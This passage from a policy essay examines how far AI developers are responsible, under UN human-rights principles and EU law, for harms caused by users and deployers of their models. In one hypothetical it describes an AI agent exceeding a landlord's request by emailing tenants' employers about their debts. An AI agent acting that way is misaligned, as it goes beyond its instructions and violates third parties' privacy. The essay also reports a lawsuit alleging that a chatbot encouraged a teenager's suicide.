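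A developer's involvement can still change after the release. It can't recall copies that have already been downloaded, so it would be unfair to treat its failure to do so as a continuing omission. But it can withdraw the download, warn others and change its next model. Releasing a new version with the same weakness would be a new decision, made with much better knowledge of the consequences.

### AI agents

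An AI agent carries out tasks for a user, such as sending emails or making purchases, often through many steps that the user does not individually approve. This makes it harder to separate the user's conduct from the developer's.

Suppose a landlord tells an agent to get his tenants to pay their overdue rent, and the agent finds out where they work and emails their employers about the debts. The landlord did not ask it to violate anyone's privacy and may not have wanted it to. If his instruction was reasonable and the developer had not adequately tested how the agent would pursue it, this looks more like a product failure than downstream misuse. The developer might have contributed to the harm, or even caused it. If another firm had given the agent access to the tenants' records and told it to be aggressive, that firm would share responsibility.

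Where the user does intend harm, an agent can make the developer's contribution more substantial. A chatbot that drafts one letter for a fraudster has a limited effect, whereas an agent that finds the victims, writes to each of them and answers their questions is carrying out most of the fraud. The fraud may also be harder to detect, because each step can look innocent. But if the agent runs on the developer's servers, the developer may be able to see the whole sequence, and it would then be reasonable to expect its safeguards to cover that sequence as well as single requests.

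In its 2026 guidance, the OECD warns that two AI systems may be harmless separately but more dangerous when they can interact without guardrails. If one company's agent passes private information to another company's agent, which publishes it, neither developer may have been able to see the full problem. The existing factors still apply, but each developer would need to consider foreseeable interactions between agents as well as its own users.

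### Is every developer a contributor?

A developer could object that some misuse of a general-purpose model is always foreseeable. If foreseeability is enough to make a company a contributor, even the most careful developer becomes one the day it releases a model.

None of the tests treats foreseeability alone as enough to establish contribution. OHCHR considered this issue in relation to banks and said that contribution depends on a bank's actions or omissions, and that it would be unreasonable to hold a bank to have contributed to every harm associated with its services regardless of its efforts. A bank that misses a risk has not necessarily fallen short if it can show that it took reasonable steps to look for such risks. The same would be true of a developer that foresaw fraud, took sensible precautions and was deceived anyway.

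The objection has some force against the word "reasonable", because nobody has established how much testing or monitoring is enough for a general-purpose model, and safeguards that seem ambitious one year may be routine the next. OHCHR leaves disputes to dialogue with the people affected and to legitimate grievance processes. Until some of those processes have dealt with AI developers, a careful developer can't be certain it has done enough.

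A strict threshold raises the opposite worry. If a company counted as contributing only if it actually knew about a particular misuse, it could protect itself by keeping no records and asking its customers no questions.

In principle, the "should have known" standard prevents a developer from avoiding responsibility by not investigating. OHCHR says that a bank without appropriate due diligence may miss risks and so fail to act on them, and it considers the quality of due diligence when deciding whether the bank contributed. A developer that investigates and then takes reasonable steps is better placed than one that never investigates. The OECD's requirement of a substantial contribution does not change this, because it concerns the size of the developer's effect on the harm, which ignorance does not reduce.

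In practice, a developer may still benefit from ignorance. If it keeps few records, victims have little evidence of what it should have known, so it can more easily deny contributing and avoid providing remedy. Victims would have a better chance of obtaining remedy if developers had to document their safety tests and how they handled complaints.

Monitoring every conversation for misuse would itself threaten users' privacy, because people discuss their health, relationships and politics with chatbots. A developer can still learn a great deal about misuse from testing before release, reports from victims and automated checks for the most serious abuses. If it has used none of these, it can't reasonably cite users' privacy to explain why it didn't know.

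## Do developers' arguments for placing responsibility on deployers and users succeed?

Developers' arguments for placing responsibility on deployers and users rarely relieve the developer of all responsibility. Direct linkage doesn't require fault, so a developer can be directly linked to a harm even if someone else knew more or made the harmful choice. The arguments work better against a claim that the developer contributed to the harm, and some are good reasons to limit what developers must do as due diligence.

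### What the companies have accepted

Several large technology companies have endorsed the UNGPs, so they can't easily treat their customers' conduct as no concern of theirs. Amnesty International wrote to ten companies while preparing *Violations in the Shell* (2026), its briefing on generative AI, and five replied. Meta, Amazon and the chipmaker Intel affirmed their commitment to the UNGPs. OpenAI cited its supplier code, its usage policies and its Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave. Amnesty's account of OpenAI's reply mentions no commitment to the UNGPs, but that doesn't mean OpenAI rejects them. Google, DeepSeek, Midjourney and Stability AI had not replied when Amnesty published.

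Microsoft's reply dealt mainly with environmental risks. In its human rights statement, Microsoft describes a responsibility that runs from a product's initial design to its deployment.

*Human Rights and the regulation of artificial intelligence* (2026) records evidence that Microsoft and Meta also gave to Britain's parliamentary Joint Committee on Human Rights in February 2026. Neither company tried to place all responsibility on its customers. Ginny Badanes of Microsoft said that "responsibility does not stop at launch". Rob Sherman of Meta spoke of an "immense responsibility", but would not say who should be legally responsible if a chatbot manipulated a vulnerable person. He thought a court would have to ask who had been best placed to guard against the harm.

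### The deployer knows the context

A hospital knows which patients its chatbot will advise and whether a doctor will check the answers. The company that trained the model may know neither, and couldn't arrange for a doctor to check the answers even if it did. Badanes summarised Microsoft's view as "responsibility follows meaningful control", with developers, deployers and platforms each controlling different things. Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, finds a similar principle in EU law, alongside foreseeability, benefit and capability.

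This is a good argument about harms that depend on context. If the hospital ignored the developer's instructions, removed the doctor's check and gave a patient a dangerous dose, the developer probably would not have contributed to the harm.

But the developer controls things the hospital can't, such as the training data and the model's built-in safeguards. Committee member Peter Swallow asked Badanes how Microsoft could control bias in its assistant Copilot when other companies' models power it. Badanes replied that Microsoft has more control over its own models, and that it can apply its checks to the others when it deploys them but not during training. A small firm or a hospital will have more difficulty than Microsoft.

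The Joint Committee on Human Rights reached a similar conclusion in *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026). It found "far too much freedom" for developers to pass liability to deployers, who often have less power and fewer resources and are not in the best position to identify risks. It wanted responsibility to rest with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. Microsoft and Meta had told the committee much the same thing, so the disagreement is mostly about who is usually best able to prevent the harm.

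Control also matters less under the UNGPs than Badanes's principle suggests, because a lack of leverage does not reduce the scope of a company's responsibility. The deployer's better knowledge can therefore rule out a finding that the developer contributed when the harm arose from something only the deployer could see, but it doesn't rule out linkage.

### The user made the choice

Lawyers often treat one person's free and deliberate act as breaking the causal chain between someone else's earlier act and the harm. Using a chatbot to write phishing emails is such an act. Badanes, using fraud as an example, thought the person who misused the technology should be held responsible. She added that companies on the product side should still look for gaps that made the fraud too easy, and that responsibility could be shared.

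Her concession fits the UNGPs well. If another person's choice always broke the causal chain, facilitating a harm would almost never count as contributing to it. The argument shows who caused the harm, but the developer may still have contributed. The user's choice is a much stronger defense for the developer when the user had to defeat careful safeguards than when he only had to ask.

OpenAI has taken a harder line in court. The parents of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide in 2025, sued the company that August, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged him. OpenAI denied that ChatGPT caused his death. According to TechSpot, it attributed the harm, "directly and proximately, in whole or in part", to his misuse of the product, including "unforeseeable use". OpenAI made this argument only "to the extent that any 'cause' can be attributed to this tragic event", according to a longer quotation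 in Futurism.

This is a defence against legal liability, and defendants commonly plead every available ground. We therefore can't infer from it how OpenAI would classify its involvement under the UNGPs.

The argument would be weak under the UNGPs. Raine was the victim as well as the user, and a suicidal teenager's decisions are a poor example of free and deliberate choice. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* reports the parents' allegation that OpenAI's monitoring system flagged more than 200 mentions of suicide by their son, while ChatGPT mentioned it 1,275 times. If that is correct, OpenAI had warnings about this particular user, and the important question is how it responded.

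### The terms forbid it

OpenAI also argued that Raine had broken its terms of service, which prohibit users from seeking advice on suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, called the response "disturbing" and said OpenAI "tries to find fault in everyone else", as PC Gamer reported.

Terms of use have more merit than this case suggests. They set out for customers what the developer won't allow and give the developer a contractual basis for closing an account. A developer with no rule against covert surveillance would find it harder to cut off a customer that was conducting it but paying its bills and breaking no law.

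However, usage policies do little if nobody enforces them. Amnesty International criticises developers for relying on policies that cannot be enforced, which it describes as "shifting the onus from company to user". Most of its briefing concerns the scraping of personal data to train models, and it gives little detail about how particular developers police their terms. The briefing's case against relying on unenforced terms is therefore convincing, but it offers weaker support for the claim that developers in general don't enforce them.

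A ban can even count against the developer, because a company that prohibits a use has evidently foreseen it. It is therefore difficult for OpenAI to argue both that a use was unforeseeable and that its rules prohibited it.

Terms of use don't by themselves defeat a claim that a developer contributed to a harm or is linked to it. If the developer enforces them, they can be among the reasonable steps that make it linked to the harm rather than a contributor.

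### A general-purpose tool has many good uses

Few people would blame the maker of a word processor for a blackmail letter typed on it. Intel, whose chips are even more general than AI models, made a version of this argument to Amnesty International. It wrote that it "may not control all end uses of our products", but also that it holds customers and partners to its standards. A model developer could add that withholding a model would also hurt the people who benefit from it, including patients and students.

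The argument succeeds against the claim that releasing a general-purpose model is enough to make its developer a contributor to all later misuse. This is consistent with the OECD's view that creating the general conditions for harm does not necessarily count as contributing to it.

The argument from a model's good uses is much weaker against a claim about a specific misuse. Under the UNGPs, involvement is assessed separately for each harm, and good works elsewhere do not offset a failure to respect human rights. A model that helps a million students with algebra can still have an inadequate safeguard against sexual images of their classmates. Unlike the maker of a word processor, a model's developer can train its product to refuse some requests while answering others, so it can often prevent much of the harm and keep nearly all the benefits. The model's good uses are never a defence to linkage,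 and they are no defence to contribution where the developer could easily have done this, as with plain requests to Grok for sexualised images.

Sherman made a related argument for open models, which he called a "glass box" because anyone can examine how they work. Amnesty International agrees that openness can bring transparency, but thinks that it rarely provides accountability and that developers can use it to avoid responsibility for design choices. Outside inspection may well reveal a weakness in a model, but the developer still had the best opportunity to fix it before millions of people could download the model.

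### Nobody can vet millions of users

This is the most persuasive of the five arguments as a limit on due diligence. A developer can't interview everyone who opens an account, and having staff read every conversation would seriously invade users' privacy. The OECD accepts that companies may focus on the most significant risks. If a developer has sensible automated checks and acts on the reports it receives, its failure to notice one careful fraudster doesn't show that it contributed to the fraud.

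But some of the gravest misuse comes from large customers that are easy to identify. Microsoft's work for the Israeli military is an example, although the best-documented part concerns cloud storage. In May 2025, Microsoft announced that internal and external reviews had found no evidence of misuse. It acknowledged that it could not see how customers used its software on their own servers, according to a shareholder proposal on the website of IPJC (2026), a faith-based justice organisation. *The Guardian* then reported that an Israeli military unit was storing mass surveillance data on Palestinians in Microsoft's cloud. By late September, Microsoft had restricted the military's use of certain technologies, as another group of investors recounts in *Microsoft Has a Due Diligence Problem*.

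Microsoft hired the law firm Covington & Burling for a second review. Microsoft's *Summary of 2025 External Investigation Follow Up* explains that the company's terms do not allow mass surveillance of civilians, but that it also protects its customers' privacy. Neither Microsoft nor its advisers looked at the content that Israel's defence ministry had stored.

The second review nevertheless found enough for Microsoft to act, so reading customers' files can't be the only way to discover misuse. But by then journalists had told Microsoft where to look, and they had relied on information that Microsoft said it could not access. It would be unfair to assume that a better first review would have found everything the journalists did.

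Even so, a military at war stands out among Microsoft's millions of customers as an obvious candidate for closer examination. Investor Advocates for Social Justice's *Ineffective, Inadequate, and Improper* (2026) counts at least 635 active subscriptions with the Israeli military and reports that employees had been raising the same risks since 2024. The investors are campaigning for a shareholder proposal, so they have an interest in presenting the warnings as clear. But Microsoft could question such a customer about its plans, set conditions on particular services and investigate employees' concerns without opening the customer's files.

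The investors want Microsoft to publish a report on how well its due diligence detects and addresses this kind of misuse. Their proposal won 26.34% of the vote in 2025, according to PRI's *Report on Human Rights Due Diligence at Microsoft Corporation*, and shareholders will vote on a new version on 8 December 2026. Before the 2025 vote, Microsoft's *Additional Proxy Materials (DEFA14A)* (2025) announced a new review portal and stronger due diligence.

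Having many users can therefore limit how closely a developer must examine ordinary accounts. It can also help the developer rebut a claim that it contributed to a harm that was hard to detect. It doesn't excuse failing to examine an army or a police force. The developer can also still be linked to harm done by a business customer, though this is less certain for harm done by individual users.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

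All five arguments are about how much a developer can know or control. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026 raises a different problem, because Anthropic knew which uses it objected to and its customer was more powerful than it was.

The US government and military had used Anthropic's products since 2024. According to Amnesty International, Anthropic's contracts prohibited use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons without oversight. When Anthropic refused to change those terms, the Pentagon designated it a "supply chain risk" on 6 March 2026. Anthropic challenged the designation in court.

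Amnesty writes that the government "ignored" the limits, and mentions reports that the US military used Anthropic's model Claude in strikes on Iran. Those reports don't establish that the government breached them, because the strikes were not domestic surveillance, and using a model in a military campaign does not necessarily mean letting a weapon operate without human oversight. The Pentagon's demand for different terms is better evidence about leverage than the strikes.

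Anthropic had enough leverage to put limits in the contract, but the Pentagon could retaliate when the company insisted on keeping them. A developer in that position can't count on changing the customer's conduct, especially if the customer can buy a similar model elsewhere. Other companies had already relaxed their restrictions. Meta opened its Llama models to US national security agencies and defence contractors in November 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to develop AI for weapons and surveillance in early 2025.

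The UNGPs suggest working with other companies to increase leverage. If the leading developers had all insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would have had fewer alternatives and less reason to punish one of them. Competition for government contracts makes such an agreement difficult, and competition law might restrict what the companies could agree to.

A developer with little leverage over its customer can still decide what to supply. If it removed a limit under pressure and then knowingly supplied a model for unlawful mass surveillance, it could not cite the customer's power to show that it was only linked to the harm, because it would have chosen to help. If it refused, the surveillance might go ahead with a competitor's model, but the developer would not be contributing through that model.

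Refusal may be very expensive, and the UNGPs do not guarantee a company protection from the cost. Under Principle 19, a company that stays in a business relationship linked to abuse should be able to show that it is still trying to reduce the harm, and should be prepared to accept the consequences of staying. Under Principle 23, a company facing conflicting legal requirements should comply with the law but look for ways to honour human rights as far as it can. A government customer's commercial demand is not in itself a legal requirement, but a developer would have a stronger excuse if a government used a legal order to compel supply.

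### Does the law already place the duty downstream?

Developers sometimes have good reason to say that the law gives deployers duties of their own. It doesn't follow that the law gives developers none. The EU's AI Act and its Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive, both adopted in 2024, treat downstream use quite differently:

| | AI Act | Due diligence directive |
|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Developers of general-purpose models, and companies that supply or use AI systems | Very large companies in any industry |
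| Duties relevant to downstream use | Developers must document their models and inform firms that build on them. Developers of the most powerful models must also assess and reduce systemic risks | Downstream duties cover partners that distribute, transport or store a product for the company, but not customers' use of it |
| Timing | Duties on developers of new general-purpose models began in August 2025, and the Commission's power to fine those developers began in August 2026 | Companies must comply from July 2029 |

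The AI Act contradicts the claim that duties fall only on deployers. Teichmann explains that the Act divides them along the value chain, largely according to control and foreseeability. Deployers of high-risk systems must arrange human oversight, monitor performance and keep logs for at least six months. Developers must give downstream firms the information those firms need to meet their own obligations. The Act scheduled the requirements for model developers first, and they had taken effect by November 2025, when the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, which include most of the deployers' duties.

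The duty to reduce systemic risks comes closest to what the UNGPs expect. The Act presumes that a model poses such risks if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> calculations, and it defines systemic risk to include foreseeable, large-scale harm to fundamental rights. A developer of one of these models must therefore consider what other people might do with it. However, the duty would not cover a man using a model to harass one colleague, because that is not a systemic risk, even though it would be an adverse impact under the UNGPs.

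The Act relaxes some documentation duties for open models, which Teichmann justifies on the grounds that developers lose control of a model after releasing it. That exemption doesn't apply to models with systemic risk, so EU lawmakers evidently did not think that publishing a powerful model ends its developer's responsibility for it.

The due diligence directive is more helpful to developers. Its downstream duties cover only distribution, transport and storage carried out for the developer, so they would not apply if a software firm bought access to a model and used it to spy on its employees. A complainant might argue that weak safeguards were a failure in the developer's own operations, which the directive covers, but that would be a harder case to make. EU lawmakers also agreed in December 2025 to limit the directive to companies with more than 5,000 employees and a turnover above €1.5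 billion or, for foreign companies, the same turnover within the EU. A company with a few hundred employees could develop a widely used model and remain outside the directive.

The EU directive doesn't address customers' use, but this doesn't transfer the developer's duty to deployers. A developer can comply fully with the directive and still fall short of the UNGPs.

British law has a different weakness. The Joint Committee on Human Rights found that it does not target those who create and shape AI systems. The committee called for an AI bill and a new regulator in September 2026. The government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments, according to Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights*. A contract may determine whether the developer or its customer pays a claim, but it can't change what the developer did before the harm occurred.
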